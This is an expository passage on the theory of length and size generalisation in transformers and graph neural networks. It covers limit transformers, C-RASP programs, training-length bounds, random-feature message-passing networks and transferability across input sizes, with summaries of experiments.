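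One way to compare transformers of different widths is to describe each one by products of its parameters. For example, the position encodings p_i and p_j affect the first layer's attention scores partly through the single number p_i·(KᵀQ)p_j, however long the vectors are. This description leads to a *limit transformer*, a single mathematical object that accepts inputs of every length. It has fixed width and precision, and it adds a term φ(i, j) to the attention score for positions i and j.

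If φ could be any function, it could contain unlimited advice. Huang and colleagues therefore impose two conditions. The position encodings must repeat with some fixed period, and φ must depend only on the distance between i and j and must equal 0 beyond some fixed distance. A finite list of numbers then describes the whole object.

The learner also needs a rule that favours such solutions. When n is 100, the training inputs have at most 50 symbols, so positions 70 apart never occur in the same input. Their attention score doesn't affect the fit, but a large score would cause errors on longer inputs. The learner therefore minimises a *regulariser*, a penalty that grows with the number of layers and heads, the precision and the size of the weights, but not with the width. One term takes the position scores, computed as in the first layer, and adds up their squares over all distances for every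 layer and head. This pushes unused scores towards 0.

Huang and colleagues prove that two statements are equivalent:

- A limit transformer that satisfies the two conditions computes the target function.
- The penalty stays bounded as n grows, and from some n onwards every T_n is correct on all inputs up to length n.

Because the penalty is bounded, the proof only has to consider finitely many limit transformers. Each wrong one makes an error at some finite length, so once the training inputs are long enough to include all these errors, only correct ones remain. If no suitable limit transformer exists, as for copying arbitrary strings or adding binary numbers, the learner's solutions must keep growing in depth, precision or some other penalised quantity as the inputs get longer, so they form a family of networks rather than one algorithm.

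Ordinary training doesn't cover every input up to length n/2 or minimise this penalty. Huang and colleagues argue that standard random starting weights keep the position term small in wide networks. If so, the penalty roughly models a tendency that ordinary training already has.

### Programs that count

Huang and colleagues use *C-RASP*, a small programming language introduced by Yang and Chiang, to find out which tasks have a limit transformer. A C-RASP program computes a truth value or a count at every position of a string. It can count the positions so far where a condition holds, add and subtract counts, and compare them.

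For example, a program can check whether brackets match by subtracting the number of closing brackets so far from the number of opening ones at each position. On the string `())(`, this difference is 1, 0, −1 and 0. The program then counts the positions where the difference is negative. It accepts only if that count and the final difference are both 0, so it rejects this string because the difference is negative at the third position.

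An extended version can also test a position's remainder after division by a fixed number and look back a fixed distance. Every program in this version has a limit transformer that satisfies the two conditions, so the theorem guarantees that the idealised learner generalises.

Parity has no such program. On strings that contain only 1s, parity alternates as the string gets longer, but any comparison of counts eventually stays true or stays false. A test for even positions solves this special case, because the last position equals the number of 1s, but it doesn't help when 0s are scattered among the 1s.

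### From 50 symbols to 150

Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on lengths 51 to 100 and 101 to 150. An output counted as correct only if every symbol in it was right. The theory predicted the outcome on all eight algorithmic tasks:

| Task | C-RASP program? | In AC0? | Generalised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent symbol, out of 2 or 26 | yes | no | yes |
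| Three interleaved majority problems | yes, with position tests | no | yes |
| Sorting distinct numbers | yes | yes | yes |
| Copying without repeated symbols | yes, with position tests | yes | yes |
| Copying strings of two symbols | no | yes | no |
| Adding binary numbers | no | yes | no |
| Parity | no | no | no |

The first row covers two tasks. Membership in AC0 predicts nothing here, and all eight tasks are in TC0.

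The two copying tasks illustrate the restriction on positions. If no symbol repeats, a transformer can find the last symbol it wrote in the original string and write the one that follows. If symbols repeat, the last symbol occurs in many places, so the transformer has to keep track of exactly where it is in the string.

A four-layer transformer with position encodings reached 100% accuracy on parity at the lengths it was trained on, up to 50, but failed on longer strings. Training had not found the algorithm that solves parity at every length.

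The theory's predictions also held for 17 regular languages. Huang and colleagues found programs for 13 of them and proved that the other four have none, and transformers generalised only on the 13 with programs. One of the other four consists of strings whose last symbol other than 2 is a 0. A recurrent network needs only one bit of memory to recognise these strings.

The reported accuracies are averages over five runs that had reached 100% at the training lengths, except for the largest models, which often stopped at about 99%. Huang and colleagues chose the size of each model partly by its accuracy on lengths 51 to 100, so only the results for lengths 101 to 150 are an independent test.

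*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports the same pattern for regular languages, with training lengths up to 200 and test lengths up to 500. Accuracy stayed high for languages in C-RASP and fell as inputs grew longer for the others. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) proves that C-RASP has the same expressive power as transformers that round to fixed precision everywhere except inside attention, with one level of nested counting per layer. In its experiments, the depth of nesting a task requires predicted how many layers a transformer needed to generalise.

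### How long must the training inputs be?

The theorem of Huang and colleagues guarantees that some training length is enough but doesn't specify that length. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, a 2025 paper by Chen, Ma and Li, gives computable bounds on it for C-RASP programs of depth one and some of depth two. For the majority problem, a learner restricted to depth-one programs needs training strings only up to a length quadratic in the largest constant its programs may contain.

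Yang and colleagues prove that no computable bound exists for depth two in general. A short program can accept only those strings whose letter counts solve a given polynomial equation. For instance, the smallest solution of x² = 61y² + 1 in positive whole numbers has x = 1,766,319,049. On all strings of up to a billion symbols, a program that accepts only strings encoding such a solution therefore gives the same answers as one that rejects everything.

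No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary equation of this kind has a solution, so none can compute a sufficient training length from the size of the program. Such a length still exists for every size, because there are only finitely many programs to tell apart. The thresholds in the unary halting problem also exist but cannot be computed.

At fixed precision, the problem becomes computable. Yang and colleagues show that training strings whose length is exponential in the program's size are enough, and that some programs require strings that long.

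*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) adds the number of training strings to the analysis. A fixed-precision transformer without position encodings moves through a limited number of stages as it reads a string and never returns to an earlier one. If the task is to check whether a string contains all 15 letters of an alphabet, each stage corresponds to the set of letters seen so far. Only about three in a million random strings of length 15 contain all 15 letters, but 78% of those of length 60 do, so a network can learn more from a few long strings than from many short ones.

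For N random training strings of length up to K over an alphabet of s letters, their bound on the error at any greater length is

error ≤ (s/(s − 1))·B/(N·a(K)).

B depends mainly on the sizes of the network and the solution, and a(K) is a lower bound on the chance that a string of length K reaches a final stage. Raising K from the shortest useful length C to s·C reduces the required number of strings by a factor of at least s^C/2.

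In experiments on inputs five times the training length, using longer training strings greatly reduced how many were needed. The constants in the bound are too large to give realistic numbers for a particular model. Henry and colleagues also assume that the learner fits its data perfectly, and they kept only the training runs that did.

### One predictor for every graph size

Nerem, Black and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Random-Feature MPNNs Across Graph Sizes*, study graph neural networks with random features. They average the output over the random starting numbers to obtain a predictor F, and compare two ways of approximating a target T to within ε:

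- Fixed size: for every N there is a predictor F_N with |F_N(G) − T(G)| ≤ ε for all graphs G with N vertices.
- Size-uniform: there is one predictor F with |F(G) − T(G)| ≤ ε for all graphs G.

The size-uniform version requires one network and one error bound for all graphs. Earlier work proved that networks with continuous random features can approximate every target at any fixed size. Nerem and colleagues prove that this fails across sizes if the network is *stable*, meaning that there is a constant L such that changing every starting number by at most δ changes the output by at most L·δ on every graph. Networks that aggregate by mean or maximum and average over the vertices at the end meet this condition. Those that use plain sums meet it if the number of neighbours is bounded.

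Stability makes most digits of the random numbers irrelevant. If each vertex has one number between 0 and 1, rounding it to the nearest of m evenly spaced values changes the output by at most L/(2m). For L = 10 and an error of 0.01, 500 values, or colours, are enough for graphs of every size. In a graph with a million vertices, about 2,000 vertices share each colour, so the colours no longer identify them.

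To prove that this matters, Nerem and colleagues build pairs of graphs from many blocks, each consisting of a hexagon and two triangles. Connecting gadgets make the two graphs in a pair look the same if the colours fail to separate the hexagon from the triangles in even one block. Separation fails in a block when the hexagon's six vertices all share a colour and the triangles' six vertices all share a colour. With q colours, the probability of this is 1/q^10 per block.

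With two colours and 10,000 blocks, a random colouring avoids this in every block about once in 17,500 trials, and with 20,000 blocks about once in 300 million. In general, telling apart two such graphs with n vertices takes a number of trials exponential in n/q^10. Extra colours help far more than extra trials, since with ten colours a block fails only once in ten billion colourings. But a stable network has the same effective number of colours on every graph, so it fails on large enough pairs. The recurrent networks with random features described in an earlier section avoid this limit because their states and running times grow with the graph.

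Many useful tasks need only a fixed number of colours. For example, one network with four colours can detect whether a path of four vertices starts at a given vertex. Fifty trials keep the chance of missing such a path below 1% on graphs of any size, and the network produces no false positives.

Nerem and colleagues also prove that if the target is stable in a suitable sense, some finite set of training graphs is enough to learn it for graphs of every size. If a network's error on those graphs plus a penalty for excessive sensitivity is low enough, the network is close to the target on all graphs. This doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find such a network, or that an ordinary data set contains the right graphs.

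In one experiment, networks were trained on random graphs of 16 or 32 vertices to find certain bridges, which are edges whose removal disconnects part of the graph. On graphs of 512 vertices, accuracy without random colours was exactly 50%, no better than chance, and it rose with the number of colours.

### When is a large input like a small one?

Levin, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *On Transferring Transferability*, ask when a network's output on a small input is informative about its output on a large one. The answer depends on which inputs of different sizes count as equivalent for the task. Suppose the set {1, 3} is equivalent to {1, 1, 3, 3}, as it is for population statistics. Then the mean stays at 2 and the maximum at 3, but the sum doubles from 4 to 8. If {1, 3} is instead equivalent to {1, 3, 0, 0}, the sum stays the same and the mean falls from 2 to 1.

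If equivalent inputs are treated as the same point, inputs of all sizes belong to one space, which also contains their infinite limits. Levin and colleagues show that a network transfers across sizes exactly when it defines a continuous function on this space. They also derive an error bound for arbitrarily large inputs, which tightens as the training inputs get larger and as the network gets less sensitive.

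Their experiments trained networks on sets of one size and tested them on larger sets. Networks based on means did best at estimating a statistical quantity of the population, while those based on maxima did best at finding the point farthest from the origin.

Continuity does not guarantee good performance, because the network may still be unable to express the target. For example, an ordinary message-passing network transferred across graph sizes but did poorly at measuring a weighted density of triangles, because it cannot express that function. The earlier experiment with clipped-ReLU networks showed that a network that can express the target also needs suitable training.

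### Isn't every real input bounded?

A language model has a maximum context length, and engineers often know roughly how large their graphs can get. One might therefore object that correctness at every size does not matter, as long as the network is large enough to handle the largest input.

Such a network always exists, but it may be too large to build. For 300-bit inputs, a lookup table would have more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe. The objection therefore works only for tasks, such as parity, that a reasonably small network can compute at the maximum input size.

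Training must still find the small network. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a version of parity that accepts only strings with an even number of 1s and at most k of them. For every k, a C-RASP program can recognise these strings by comparing the number of 1s with 0, 2, 4 and so on up to k. Huang and colleagues' theory therefore predicts that transformers will eventually generalise, but in experiments they fail even for k = 50.

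Zetzsche and colleagues explain the failure by the length of the program. They prove that the number of training strings needed is at most exponential in the program's size. The parity program grows in proportion to k, so this bound is exponential in k. A program that checks for more than k 1s only has to store k, which takes about log k bits, so the number of strings needed is at most polynomial in k. In their experiments, transformers generalised almost perfectly on this counting task. The bound for parity is only an upper limit and doesn't prove that training needs so many examples, but it fits the finding that parity is hard to learn even when a maximum on the number of 1s makes it expressible.

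Training on long examples also takes a lot of compute. If every position attends to every other, going from 4,096 to 128,000 tokens multiplies the number of attention scores per full-length example by almost 1,000. For difficult optimisation problems on graphs, Nerem and colleagues note that finding the correct answers for large training instances may take too much computation. Someone who trains on small inputs to avoid this computation depends on size generalisation, whether or not input size has a known limit.

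The objection holds when training and testing can cover the largest inputs. There are only about a million 20-bit strings, so a developer can check every one. For longer inputs, a network may do well throughout the required range even if it must fail somewhere beyond it. A developer who needs to add 60-digit numbers can train on numbers of that length and doesn't need a network that can add million-digit numbers.
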